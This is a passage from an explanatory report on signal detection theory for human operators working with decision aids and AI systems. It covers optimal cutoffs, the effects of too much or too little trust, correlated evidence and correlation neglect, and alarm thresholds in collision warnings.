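| 1 | −0.81 and 0.81 | 52% of cases | 1.30 | 74.2% | 69.1% |
| 2 | −1.67 and 1.67 | 86% of cases | 2.06 | 84.8% | 84.1% |

In the last row, a perfectly rational operator adds less than one percentage point to what the aid achieves alone. The operator's evidence is strong enough to outweigh the aid's in only 14% of cases, and in most of those cases it agrees with the aid. In 1,000 cases, the operator overrules the aid 32 times, 19 times rightly and 13 times wrongly. The operator therefore prevents a net six or seven errors, but has to examine all 1,000 cases to do so. With an aid with a sensitivity of 3, the benefit shrinks to less than one error per 1,000 cases.

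*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* measures how little such an operator decides. It defines responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the operator's answer that remains once the aid's report is known, with uncertainty measured as entropy, the standard measure in information theory. An operator who ignores the aid scores 1, and one who always repeats it scores 0. The ideal operators in the table score 0.91, 0.69 and 0.20 from top to bottom, and with an aid of 3 the score would be 0.02. The paper warns that a person in the loop may contribute almost nothing to the outcome even when the formal rules give that person the main role. Under the assumptions here, this happens without any laziness or excessive trust, because relying on the aid this much is the best policy for an operator whose aid is much better than they are.

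### A formula for quick estimates

Finding d'eff* takes a search over the aid's settings, so Meyer and Kuchar looked for a shortcut. They started from the formula for two detectors that share all their evidence, the square root of d'H² + d'A², and subtracted a term for what the yes-or-no report throws away:

d'eff* ≈ √(d'H² + d'A² − 0.3 × d'H × d'A)

They chose the coefficient by fitting it to their computed values. The best fit was 0.3024, which accounted for 99.7% of the variance. With the coefficient rounded to 0.3, predicted and computed values correlated at 0.998. As *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions* points out, the formula assumes that the aid's cutoff is the one that gives the best aided performance.

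The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation in d'eff* comes from how good the better detector is, and almost any sensible formula would capture that. A designer cares about the gain over the better detector, which is a small difference between two larger numbers. The table below compares the formula with the full calculation for an aid at the midpoint, with even odds and costs.

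| Operator's d' | Aid's d' | Full calculation | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 2.10 |

The formula is excellent when the two detectors are equally sensitive. For an aid with a sensitivity of 2 and an operator with a sensitivity of 1, it predicts a gain of 0.10, but the true gain is a little under 0.06.

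In the top row, the formula gives the pair a lower sensitivity than the operator alone. This must be an error, because the operator could always ignore the aid, so the best possible result cannot be worse than working alone. If the weaker detector's d' is r times the stronger one's, the formula multiplies the stronger d' by √(1 + r² − 0.3r), which is less than 1 whenever r is below 0.3. The shortfall is never more than about 1%, but anyone who used the formula to decide whether to add a weak aid would wrongly conclude that even an ideal operator should avoid it. In that range it is better to use the stronger detector's d' as the estimate, or to do the full calculation.

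The formula also gives 2.10 whether the operator or the aid has d' = 2, although the two arrangements perform differently. The pair makes 140 errors per 1,000 cases when the better detector decides last and 152 when it reports first. This agrees with Papastavrou and Athans' numerical result for normal evidence. A yes-or-no report loses some of the detector's evidence, and that loss matters more when the report comes from the better detector.

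### Other odds and payoffs

Setting the aid's threshold at the midpoint suits even odds and equal costs. Suppose a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, so that the best β for an operator working alone is 1/4, but the aid's threshold stays at the midpoint. With d'A = d'H = 1, the operator's best ln β is −2.19 after an alarm and −0.58 when there is no alarm. The pair then has 95.4% hits and 66.2% false alarms, and d'eff falls from 1.30 to about 1.27.

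The operator is now so willing to say "signal" that the aid's report changes the answer for only 14% of signals, compared with 42% of noise cases. The aid therefore helps mainly by preventing false alarms, so its silence should be stronger evidence of noise than it is with the cutoff at the midpoint. Papastavrou and Athans' condition puts the aid's best cutoff at about −0.56. This cutoff makes silence stronger evidence and an alarm weaker evidence, and d'eff recovers to 1.31.

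The savings are modest. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 4, and half of 1,000 cases are signals, the total cost is 465 for the operator alone, 423 with the aid's cutoff at the midpoint, and 416 with the aid at its best setting. The midpoint is a poor cutoff here, but it still provides most of the benefit if the operator knows how reliable the aid's reports are and adjusts to them.

### Too much trust and too little

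To see what happens when operators misjudge an aid, Meyer and Kuchar let the distance between the two cutoffs vary. They divided the operator's actual shift in ln β by the best shift, Δ ln β*, and treated the ratio as a measure of trust. At a ratio of 1, the operator trusts the aid the right amount. Below 1, the operator gives the aid too little weight, and d'eff approaches d'H as the ratio falls to 0. Above 1, the operator gives it too much weight, and d'eff approaches d'A as the ratio grows.

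The table gives d'eff for an operator with d' = 1, with the aid at the midpoint and even odds and costs.

| Aid's d' | Ratio 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Repeats the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.74 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When the operator and the aid are equally sensitive, the operator's trust in the aid hardly needs managing. An operator who shifts half as far as they should, or twice as far, still keeps more than half of the possible gain. With a shift of any size in the right direction, the pair does at least as well as either could alone.

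An operator who trusts a weak aid too little loses nothing relative to working alone, but one who trusts it too much can do worse. With an aid of d' = 0.5, the pair falls below the unaided operator once the shift is a little more than twice the best one. With a strong aid, the risk is too little trust. An operator with d' = 1 must make at least 70% of the best shift for the pair to match an aid of d' = 2 working alone, and at least 87% to match an aid of d' = 3.

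Meyer and Kuchar conclude that, for each pair of detectors, combining the two brings an overall benefit only within a small range of trust. For unequal detectors, this is true of any benefit large enough to matter. With an aid that has a sensitivity of 2, d'eff exceeds the aid's own sensitivity by 0.02 or more only when the ratio is between about 0.75 and 1.5. With an aid of 3, no level of trust produces a gain that large. They also claim that small errors in trust can cause significant losses, which is too strong for the cases in the table, where moderate errors have moderate effects. But the possible loss is still much larger than the possible gain. Over 1,000 cases with an aid of 2, an operator who makes the best shift makes six or seven fewer errors than the aid alone, while one who makes only half of that shift makes 18 more. With an aid of 3, making half of the best shift again adds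 about 18 errors, and even the best shift prevents almost none.

In laboratory tests, people have usually shifted too little in response to good aids. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found that performance was furthest from the optimum with the most reliable aid. The table suggests that operators should not be cautious about shifting when an aid is that reliable.

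Other models of the same situation lead to similar warnings. Berger and colleagues found that taking more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) identifies conditions under which showing people an informative AI signal makes their decisions strictly worse. An ideal decision-maker could ignore the signal, so the harm in these models comes from how people use it.

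The trust ratio describes behaviour accurately only if operators really do keep two cutoffs and merely place them badly. Bartlett and McCarley object that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will look like a pair of shifted cutoffs. They consider, for example, a coin-flip model in which the operator forms a verdict alone, keeps it if the aid agrees, and otherwise picks one of the two answers at random. With d'A = d'H = 1 and both cutoffs at the midpoint, this operator's answers would give apparent cutoffs of −0.71 after an alarm and 0.71 after silence. These are close to the ideal values of −0.81 and 0.81, yet the pair's d'eff is only 1.00, no better than either detector alone. The random choices do, however, lower the operator's apparent sensitivity within each condition from 1 to 0.62. To find out why a pair performs badly, an analyst therefore has to check how well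 the operator discriminates after an alarm and after silence, as well as how far the cutoffs move. Telling a coin-flipper to trust the aid more would not fix the underlying fault, because the operator would still treat strong and weak evidence alike.

### Workload and other uses of an aid

Meyer and Kuchar do not think the decision to install an aid should rest on d'eff* alone. An aid can add to the operator's workload and make the task harder even when it raises the pair's calculated sensitivity. It can also save work, because reading a warning light may take less effort than studying the instruments behind it. An aid with a sensitivity of 0.5 that adds only 0.08 to an operator's sensitivity might be worth installing if it lets the same person watch twice as many gauges, although the calculation would then need the operator's d'H while watching all of them.

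People also use aids for purposes other than detection. Meyer and Kuchar cite a study of nuclear power plant operators as evidence that aids serve complex functions for experienced staff, and suggest an aid may help a person keep track of the overall situation. A model that scores each case as a hit, miss, false alarm or correct rejection does not measure this benefit.

They say that an aid should either improve detection or bring some other benefit that its supporters can state clearly. If its supporters can demonstrate neither, the designer should think hard about leaving it out. The same reasoning applies to adding a person to an aid that already works well. When the aid is much the better detector, the case for including the operator has to rest on something other than accuracy, unless he or she has information or skills that d'H does not capture.

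## When the person and the aid share information

A simple formula gives the best possible combined d' when the aid is graded, meaning that it reports how strong its evidence is. A longer version covers the common case in which the operator and the aid examine the same material and the same things mislead them both.

### The limit for independent evidence

Suppose the aid displays its evidence as a number, xA, and the operator's own evidence is xH, both measured from the midpoint. The log likelihood ratio of each observation is its value times the detector's d', and for independent observations the two add up. An ideal operator therefore bases the decision on the sum

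d'H × xH + d'A × xA

A signal raises the mean of this sum by d'H² + d'A², and the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives the sensitivity of the pair:

d' = √(d'H² + d'A²)

Two detectors with d' = 1 that share their evidence have a combined d' of 1.41. They are right in 76.0% of cases when signals and noise are equally common, compared with 74.2% if one is an aid that only answers yes or no. Sharing evidence helps more when the aid is the better detector. An ideal operator with d' = 1 and an aid with d' = 2 are right in 84.8% of cases if the aid answers yes or no, and in 86.8% if it shows its evidence. The operator adds 0.7 percentage points to the aid's own accuracy in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

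### Shared noise

Sorkin and Dai (1994) worked out the best performance of a group whose members' observations are correlated in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*. Their equations also apply to an operator and a graded aid. Hays (1995) sets out the model in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*. Each member's evidence contains some noise unique to that member and some that all members share. The correlation, ρ, is the shared variance divided by the total variance. For example, when a radiologist and a computer program examine the same X-ray image, the grain of the image is shared noise, while the radiologist's lapses of attention are not. If the image accounts for half of the variance in each one's evidence, ρ is 0.5.

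For two detectors, the easiest way to the answer is through the sum and the difference of their evidence. The sum contains the shared noise twice over, so its variance is 2(1 + ρ). In the difference the shared noise cancels, which leaves a variance of 2(1 − ρ). A signal raises the sum by d'H + d'A and the difference by d'H − d'A. Since the sum and the difference are independent of each other, their squared sensitivities add:

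d'² = (d'H + d'A)² / [2(1 + ρ)] + (d'H − d'A)² / [2(1 − ρ)]

This simplifies to

d'² = (d'H² + d'A² − 2ρ × d'H × d'A) / (1 − ρ²)

The best weights are proportional to d'H − ρ × d'A for the operator's evidence and d'A − ρ × d'H for the aid's. When ρ is zero, each detector's weight is proportional to its own sensitivity, as before.

| ρ | Best d', both detectors 1 | Best d', detectors 2 and 1 | Weights, stronger to weaker (2 and 1) |
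|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.07 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1 to 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 2.24 | 2 to −1 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 2.71 | 1.4 to −1 |

Combining two equally sensitive detectors always improves sensitivity, but the gain shrinks steadily as they share more information. For the unequal pair, the gain falls to zero at ρ = 0.5 and returns at higher values of ρ.

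In the model, correlation also limits how much adding members can increase a group's sensitivity. If members are equally sensitive and the correlation is only 0.25, a group of any size has less than twice the sensitivity of one member. If their evidence were independent, there would be no such limit.

### Why a weaker source can add nothing

The weaker detector can contribute only the part of its evidence that the stronger detector's evidence doesn't predict. That part is what remains after subtracting ρ times the stronger detector's reading from the weaker detector's reading. A signal raises this remainder by the weaker d' minus ρ times the stronger d'. With sensitivities of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the increase is 1 − 0.5 × 2, or zero, so the remainder is pure noise whether or not a signal is present. In general, the weaker detector adds nothing when ρ equals the weaker d' divided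 by the stronger d'.

This happens when one detector's information is part of the other's. Suppose an operator averages four equally good, independent gauges and has a d' of 2. An aid that uses only one of those gauges has a d' of 1, and its evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with the operator's. The aid's report gives this operator no new information, although it would be informative to someone who had not seen the gauges.

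Above that point the weaker source helps again, but only if it gets a negative weight. At ρ = 0.8, when noise raises the stronger detector's evidence by 2, the weaker detector's evidence is on average 1.6 higher, whereas a real signal that raises the stronger detector's evidence by 2 raises the weaker one's by only 1. A high reading from the weaker detector therefore suggests that shared noise has inflated both readings, so an ideal operator would subtract some of that reading from the stronger one. Engineers use this principle when they place a second microphone beside a noisy engine to remove its sound from a recording.

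An ordinary operator will not treat an alarm as a reason to doubt that anything is wrong, and doing so would also be risky. An operator who believes the correlation is 0.8, and so weights their own evidence by 2 and the aid's by −1, will have a d' of 1.73 if the correlation is really 0.5, which is worse than ignoring the aid. If negative weights are ruled out, the best d' for the unequal pair is 2.00 at every correlation from 0.5 upwards. Shared gauges alone cannot produce a correlation above 0.5 if both detectors average their gauges sensibly, because the correlation is only 0.5 even when the stronger detector uses every gauge the weaker one has.

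Hays attributes to the psychologist Robin Hogarth the suggestion that adding a member who lowers the correlation can be better than adding the best available member, and the formula supports this. For example, an operator with d' = 1 might choose between an aid with d' = 1.2 whose evidence has a correlation of 0.8 with the operator's, and an aid with d' = 0.7 that uses an independent sensor. A buyer who tested the two aids alone would choose the first by a wide margin, but the pair would have a d' of 1.20 with the first aid and 1.22 with the second.

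Even a graded score can leave out useful information. Suppose the operator and the aid each average two gauges, sharing one, and each has a d' of 1. Their scores have a correlation of 0.5, so the best combination of the two has a d' of 1.15. But that combination gives the shared gauge twice the weight of each of the others. If the aid displayed its gauge readings separately, the operator could weight all three gauges equally and reach a d' of 1.22.

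### An experiment with correlated displays

Hays tested the group model with eight students. On each trial, a student saw nine vertical gauges on a screen for about a third of a second and judged whether the readings came from a noise distribution with a mean of 4 or a signal distribution with a mean of 5. Hays set the difficulty by varying the standard deviation of the readings between 1.5 and 3. The students first did 1,500 to 2,000 trials alone at each level of difficulty. Their average d' was 0.76 at the hardest level and 1.53 at the easiest. At every level their efficiency, the square of their d' divided by the square of the best possible d', was about 60%.

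They then worked in groups of two, four, six or seven. Each member saw a separate screen, the group discussed the trial for as long as it liked, and the computer picked one member at random to give the group's answer. In some sessions, the readings on different members' screens were independent. In others, Hays added a part unique to each member to a part common to all, so that readings from gauges in the same position on different screens had a correlation of 0.25.

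As Sorkin and Dai's model predicts, group sensitivity rose with the number of members and fell when the displays were correlated. Pairs used their combined evidence fairly efficiently, but larger groups were less efficient.

A correlation of 0.25 lowers a pair's predicted sensitivity only slightly. Two of the students who worked together had sensitivities of 0.83 and 0.82 at the hardest level. The formula predicts a joint d' of 1.17 for them with independent evidence and 1.04 with a correlation of 0.25. The true difference was probably smaller, because each person adds private noise when reading a display. If this noise explains why the students were only about 60% efficient, the correlation between their impressions was nearer 0.15 than 0.25, and the predicted d' is 1.09. Similarly, when an operator and an aid share a sensor, their inputs are usually more correlated than the evidence on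 which they decide.

Hays also gave the four members of one group unequal displays, two easy and two hard, without telling them. The group gave more weight to the members with the better displays. This is encouraging for operators who have to learn from experience how good an aid is. However, the displays were all independent, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to disregard a weaker source that only repeats part of a stronger one. A member's estimate also counted for more when the computer had picked that member to answer for the group. An operator always gives the final answer, and might favour their own evidence over the aid's in the same way.

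### Correlation with a yes-or-no aid

With a binary aid and correlated evidence, the analyst can no longer multiply the aid's rates by the operator's, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* does. The calculation needs the bivariate normal distribution, which describes two normal variables that vary together. Write Φ₂(a, b; ρ) for the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b respectively. The pair's hit rate is

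hits = Φ₂(d'A/2 − cA, d'H/2 − c+; ρ) + Φ(d'H/2 − c−) − Φ₂(d'A/2 − cA, d'H/2 − c−; ρ)

The first term covers signals on which the aid raises an alarm and the operator agrees. The other two cover signals that the operator reports although the aid is silent. The false alarm rate has the same form, with −d'A/2 and −d'H/2 in place of d'A/2 and d'H/2.

Suppose an operator looks only after an alarm, d'A = d'H = 1, and both cutoffs are at the midpoint. If the operator's evidence is independent of the aid's, the pair has 48% hits and 9.5% false alarms. At a correlation of 0.5, the operator agrees more often with the aid's alarms, true or false, so hits rise to 55% and false alarms to 16%. d'eff drops from 1.25 to 1.10. An operator who confirms nearly every alarm may therefore be a weaker check on the aid than the agreement suggests.

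For an operator who examines every case and whose evidence is correlated with the aid's, an alarm is stronger evidence of a signal when the operator's own evidence gave no reason to expect the alarm. If the two sources of evidence are independent, an alarm from this aid is always 2.2 times as likely with a signal as without one. At a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 1.3 when the operator's evidence is one standard deviation above the midpoint and 2.0 when it is one standard deviation below.

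The best contingent cutoffs in this example move closer together, from −0.81 and 0.81 to about −0.60 and 0.60, and d'eff falls from 1.30 to 1.12. An operator who keeps the cutoffs that suit independent evidence still has a d'eff of 1.11, so getting the cutoffs slightly wrong hardly matters.

This may help explain the result of an experiment that varied the correlation directly. Participants performed a numerical detection task with and without an aid, whose observations were correlated with their own in one condition and uncorrelated in the other. The contingent cutoff model described their behaviour accurately in both conditions, and correlation did not affect how efficiently they used the aid. Efficiency is relative to the best possible result for the same pair, so equal efficiency does not mean that the correlated aid was equally useful. It also does not show that people noticed the correlation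 and adjusted to it, since with detectors of similar quality they could ignore it with almost no loss in performance.

The same mistake is more harmful when the aid is weak. Suppose the operator has d' = 1, the aid has d' = 0.5 and the correlation is 0.5. The correlation equals the ratio of the sensitivities, so an alarm gives the operator no new information. An operator who shifts their cutoffs as if the evidence were independent will have a d'eff of 0.93, which is lower than their d' of 1 without the aid.

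### Treating shared information as independent

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. People who neglect correlation treat agreement between two sources as confirmation even when both sources rely on the same evidence. If the aid is graded, such an operator weights each source in proportion to its sensitivity, and the pair's sensitivity is

d' = (d'H² + d'A²) / √(d'H² + d'A² + 2ρ × d'H × d'A)

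An operator with d' = 2 and an aid with d' = 1 reach 2.04 in this way at a correlation of 0.25, but only 1.89 at 0.5 and 1.75 at 0.8. Above a correlation of 0.31, their combined sensitivity is lower than the operator's own. This limit is r(1 + r²)/2, where r is the aid's d' divided by the operator's. The limit is lower for weaker aids, and an aid with a quarter of the operator's sensitivity does harm at any correlation above 0.13.

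When the detectors are equally good, correlation neglect does not reduce the pair's sensitivity, because equal weights are correct at any correlation. But it makes the operator overconfident. At a correlation of 0.5, combined evidence that seems to favour a signal by 9 to 1 favours it by only 4.3 to 1. If the best β is not 1, this puts the operator's cutoff in the wrong place. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, where a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, the error raises the total cost from 374 to 379. The aid is still worthwhile, since the total cost would be 405 without it.

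Overconfidence is more dangerous when signals are rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. A positive verdict from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, but if both are positive and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%. If half of each one's false alarms instead come from the same misleading feature of the scan, both raise a false alarm for 0.5% of healthy people. If both still detect 49% of real cases, two positive verdicts mean only a 9% chance of disease, but a doctor who assumed independence would believe it was 83%.

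The paper's main model concerns estimates of a quantity, such as a patient's blood loss, instead of yes-or-no decisions. The human and the AI each average some of the cues in a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. The quality of each source is its precision, the inverse of its variance, which plays the same part here as d' squared. A human who neglects the overlap always benefits from the AI if λ is below one half. With a larger overlap, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds

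(τ0 + τH) × (2λ − 1)

where τH is the precision of the human's information and τ0 that of what everybody knew beforehand. If τ0 is zero, this is the same condition as the limit on ρ for a graded aid. A weak AI that mostly repeats what the person knows does harm because the person counts the old information twice and gets little that is new.

There is also an upper limit on the AI's precision, above which the AI is more accurate alone than with this human. Suppose τ0 and τH are both 1 and the human already knows two thirds of the AI's cues. The human with AI advice is then more accurate than either alone only if the AI's precision is between about 0.7 and 1.1. If the human knows more than three quarters of the cues, no such range exists.

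These limits depend on the assumption that people never learn to allow for the overlap. In a job with regular feedback, people might learn to do so at least partly, which would make the limits too strict. The paper recommends training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from what the user already has. The second suggestion is easier to apply to an existing aid. For example, a program that marks a suspicious shape could also report whether it relied on the image the operator can see or on records the operator has not read.

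### Correlated evidence and correlated errors

Researchers who compare people with AI systems often have only a list of right and wrong answers, so they calculate the correlation between errors, which differs from the evidence correlation, ρ. For two detectors with d' = 1 and cutoffs at the midpoint, an evidence correlation of 0.5 produces an error correlation of 0.32, and 0.9 produces 0.70.

Error correlation also depends on the cutoffs. Suppose half the cases are signals and both detectors have d' = 1, but the aid's cutoff is −1 and the operator's is 1. The aid's errors are mostly false alarms and the operator's are mostly misses, so they seldom err on the same case. Their error correlation is −0.41 even if their evidence is independent. An analyst who wants to know how much information the two share should therefore separate signal from noise cases and preferably use graded ratings instead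 of verdicts.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) present an impossibility theorem in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* According to the theorem, no rule that combines two detectors' answers and confidence can beat the better detector once the correlation between their errors reaches a critical value. For two equally accurate detectors, that value is roughly their accuracy. In the paper's example, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.80, so the theorem implies that no such rule can make them more accurate together than alone.

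The two-detector formula contradicts this. Guo and colleagues also assume normally distributed evidence with equal variance, and in their model confidence rises steadily with the evidence. A rule that receives the confidence can therefore recover the evidence and add it up. For equal detectors, the formula then gives a joint d' of √[2/(1 + ρ)] times the individual d', a gain whenever ρ is below 1. For the two radiologists, an error correlation of 0.80 corresponds to an evidence correlation of about 0.96, so adding their evidence raises their accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2%.

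The proof's error is in how it treats disagreements. When two equally good detectors disagree, each is right half the time, so the pair gains if the more confident one is right more than half the time. Guo and colleagues correctly argue that the more confident detector's share of correct answers in these cases approaches one half as the correlation rises, but it reaches one half only when the correlation is 1, not at some lower correlation. The radiologists disagree on 75 cases in 1,000, and the more confident one is right in about 40 of them, just over half.

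The threshold formula can also give impossible values. For two detectors that are each right 75% of the time, its general form gives a critical correlation of 2.25, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say the formula is exact only near chance (50% accuracy), yet they apply the simplified version to detectors with accuracies of 75% and 80%.

Guo and colleagues' data fit the formula better than they fit the theorem. They analysed human and AI verdicts on images and found an average gain of 4.2% for the 2,153 pairs below the threshold and 0.3% for the 1,847 pairs above it (confidence interval −0.2% to 0.8%). A gain of a few tenths of a percentage point is about what the formula predicts for the radiologists, although Guo and colleagues treat the result as confirmation that no gain is possible.

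So the advice to look for partners with different errors is sound, even though the theorem is false. When the detectors are unequal, the weaker one adds nothing once ρ reaches the ratio of its sensitivity to the stronger one's, unless it can be given a negative weight. This limit depends only on how unequal the detectors are, whatever their overall accuracy.

Shared information can reduce the possible gain from combining two sources to zero, but it cannot make that gain negative. High correlation therefore also cannot explain why pairs so often do worse than their better member, contrary to what Guo and colleagues suggest. The loss must come from how people combine the sources, and correlation neglect is one possible cause.

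### When the operator does not know how good the aid is

The formula assumes that the sensitivities and the correlation are known. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can do when they are not all known. Their decision-maker knows how their own judgments relate to the truth and can easily compare those judgments with the AI's answers to many questions. Finding out how often the AI is right is harder, because it may require running an experiment or waiting for an event. The decision-maker wants a rule for using the AI that is guaranteed to do at least as well as working alone, for any AI quality within a plausible range.

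If the AI's relation to the truth were known, any information it added to what the person already has would help. When that relation is uncertain, the requirement is stricter. If the errors of the person and the AI are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the AI's answers need only be known to have some positive relation to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI's guaranteed quality must be high enough to outweigh the largest plausible correlation.

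An operator can be sure that the aid's best weight is positive only if the lowest plausible value of d'A exceeds the highest plausible value of ρ × d'H. If the correlation could be as high as 0.6, an operator with d' = 1 needs to be sure that the aid's d' is more than 0.6, and an operator with d' = 2 needs to be sure that it is more than 1.2. Otherwise, the operator cannot know whether the aid's report should get a positive or a negative weight, so the only safe choice is to ignore it. Skilled operators therefore need better evidence about an aid before they rely on it.

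Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's language model GPT-5. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 for predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments.

The first figure probably exaggerates how much information the forecasters shared. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is 0 or 1, subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts makes their errors correlated. Two forecasters who know nothing and pick numbers independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, would have errors with a correlation of 0.96. To measure shared information, an analyst would have to compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not.

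Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors differ more from the human ones by changing its instructions. Asking it to reason as a contrarian had the largest effect. For the survey experiments, this changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own predictions got worse, with their mean squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecasts fell to 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 under the ordinary instructions and 0.0052 for the statistically adjusted human forecasts alone. On ForecastBench, the same instruction cut the correlation to 0.50, but the combined forecasts were hardly better than the adjusted human ones (0.153 against 0.154). No other instruction produced a negative correlation on either set of questions. Byun and Wilder conclude that prompting alone does not reliably make models complement people, so developers would have to train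 them specifically to do so.

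## Where to set the alarm: collision warnings and target recognition

A designer who cannot improve an aid's sensor can still change the cutoff, often by editing one number in the software. In a collision warning, a lower cutoff also means an earlier alarm. Jones and Hansman, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, point out that an early alert gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary. The sensor may have reported a hazard that does not exist, or a real hazard may disappear before the car reaches it.

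### Driver and warning as a team

Sorkin and Woods had already found that the best cutoff for an aid alone is not the best one for the aid and its operator together. *A Distributed Signal Detection Theory Model* (Lehto and Papastavrou, 1991) applied similar reasoning to warnings. It treats the warning and the person as a tandem team, with the warning as a binary aid. The designer looks for the cutoff that gives the team the best result, assuming the person makes the best use of the warning.

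Lehto and Papastavrou showed that a warning that appears selectively is always more effective than a permanent one, such as a label on a product. In signal detection terms, a permanent label has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. Buyers may learn from it that the product can be dangerous, but they cannot use it to tell when the danger is present.

Overtaking on a two-lane road shows how the best cutoff for the team differs from the best cutoff for the warning alone. Here the signal is a gap in oncoming traffic that is too short for overtaking, so answering "signal" means staying behind. As in an earlier example, half of the cases are signals, a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, and the driver and the warning each have d' = 1. The table covers 1,000 gaps and assumes that the driver adjusts perfectly to each setting. The costs are calculated from unrounded figures.

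| Aid's cutoff | Warns when gap is too short | Warns when gap is safe | Dangerous passes | Needless waits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | 15 | 406 | 465 |
| −1.39 (best for the aid alone) | 97% | 81% | 17 | 364 | 430 |
| −0.56 (best for the team) | 86% | 52% | 21 | 330 | 416 |

The team does better with the stricter aid because a driver who fears a collision already stays behind in most doubtful cases. At the team's best setting, the warning changes the driver's choice for 54% of safe gaps but only 24% of dangerous ones, so the aid's β rises from 0.25 to 0.57 under Papastavrou and Athans' condition. The correction would lower β for a plant operator who looks only after an alarm, but a driver about to overtake watches the road anyway.

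### The overtaking experiment

Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, tested the model with ten drivers on a driving simulator. The drivers earned money for making safe passing decisions. The experiment concerned the quality of those decisions, not how well people see oncoming cars. The aid gave a warning whenever the probability that the gap was too short exceeded a cutoff, and the experimenters compared three settings:

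- At the control setting, the aid never gave a warning.
- At the setting that suits a single detector, it missed no short gaps but gave frequent false alarms.
- At the setting that the team model recommends, it missed some short gaps but gave no false alarms.

Drivers performed best with the team setting. The single-detector setting was better than no warning, even though four of the ten drivers occasionally ignored the warning and made risky attempts to pass. Lehto and colleagues suggest that earlier false alarms may have led them to ignore it.

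The result is good evidence for a stricter warning than designers would choose by looking at the aid alone, but weaker evidence for the model's exact cutoff. The team setting produced no false alarms, so drivers could obey every warning and did not need to weigh it against their own view of the road, as drivers in the model do. A slightly higher or lower cutoff might have worked just as well, and the experiment included only two settings at which the aid gave any warnings.

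### How often an alarm is true

Drivers do not see an aid's hit and false alarm rates. They notice how often its alarms turn out to be true, a proportion known as the positive predictive value:

P(signal | alarm) = P(signal) × HA / [P(signal) × HA + P(noise) × FA]

When signals are rare, noise cases far outnumber them, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true alarms. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) saw this as a problem for collision warnings even as radars became cheap and reliable and detection algorithms improved.

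Suppose an aid with d' = 3, far better than those in the previous examples, checks the road 100,000 times, and 100 of those checks involve a real danger.

| Aid's cutoff | Dangers detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.83 | 99 | 25,100 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 93 | 6,700 | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 2 | 31 | 23 | 57% |

A designer who wants to miss almost nothing would choose the cutoff in the top row, where about 250 alarms in 251 are wrong. Even with a better sensor (d' = 4), the aid would give about 4,700 false alarms for the same 99 detections, so only 2% of its alarms would be true. Silence at the top-row cutoff, however, is almost always correct, with one missed danger in about 75,000 silent checks.

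*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how the proportion of true warnings affects people's reactions. Participants responded to warnings while doing a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties based on tracking accuracy and response speed. They responded quickly when most warnings were true and slowly when few were. In between, response times fell into a fast and a slow cluster. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), responses were mostly quick when at least 39% of warnings were true and mostly slow when 25% were.

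To reach 39%, the aid in the table would need a cutoff of about 1.7, at which it misses nearly six dangers in ten. But the 39% figure depends on the incentives. Getty and colleagues found that their participants' strategies were close to optimal for the experiment's bonuses and penalties. If the penalty for a slow response had been larger, reacting quickly to less reliable warnings would have been a better strategy.

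People do not always respond so sensibly. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When no more than half of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most used one of two strategies that left many alarms unanswered. People in such tasks often use probability matching, responding to about 80% of alarms if about 80% are true. Someone who picks those 80% at random is right on about 68% of alarms (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with about 80% for someone who responds to all of them.

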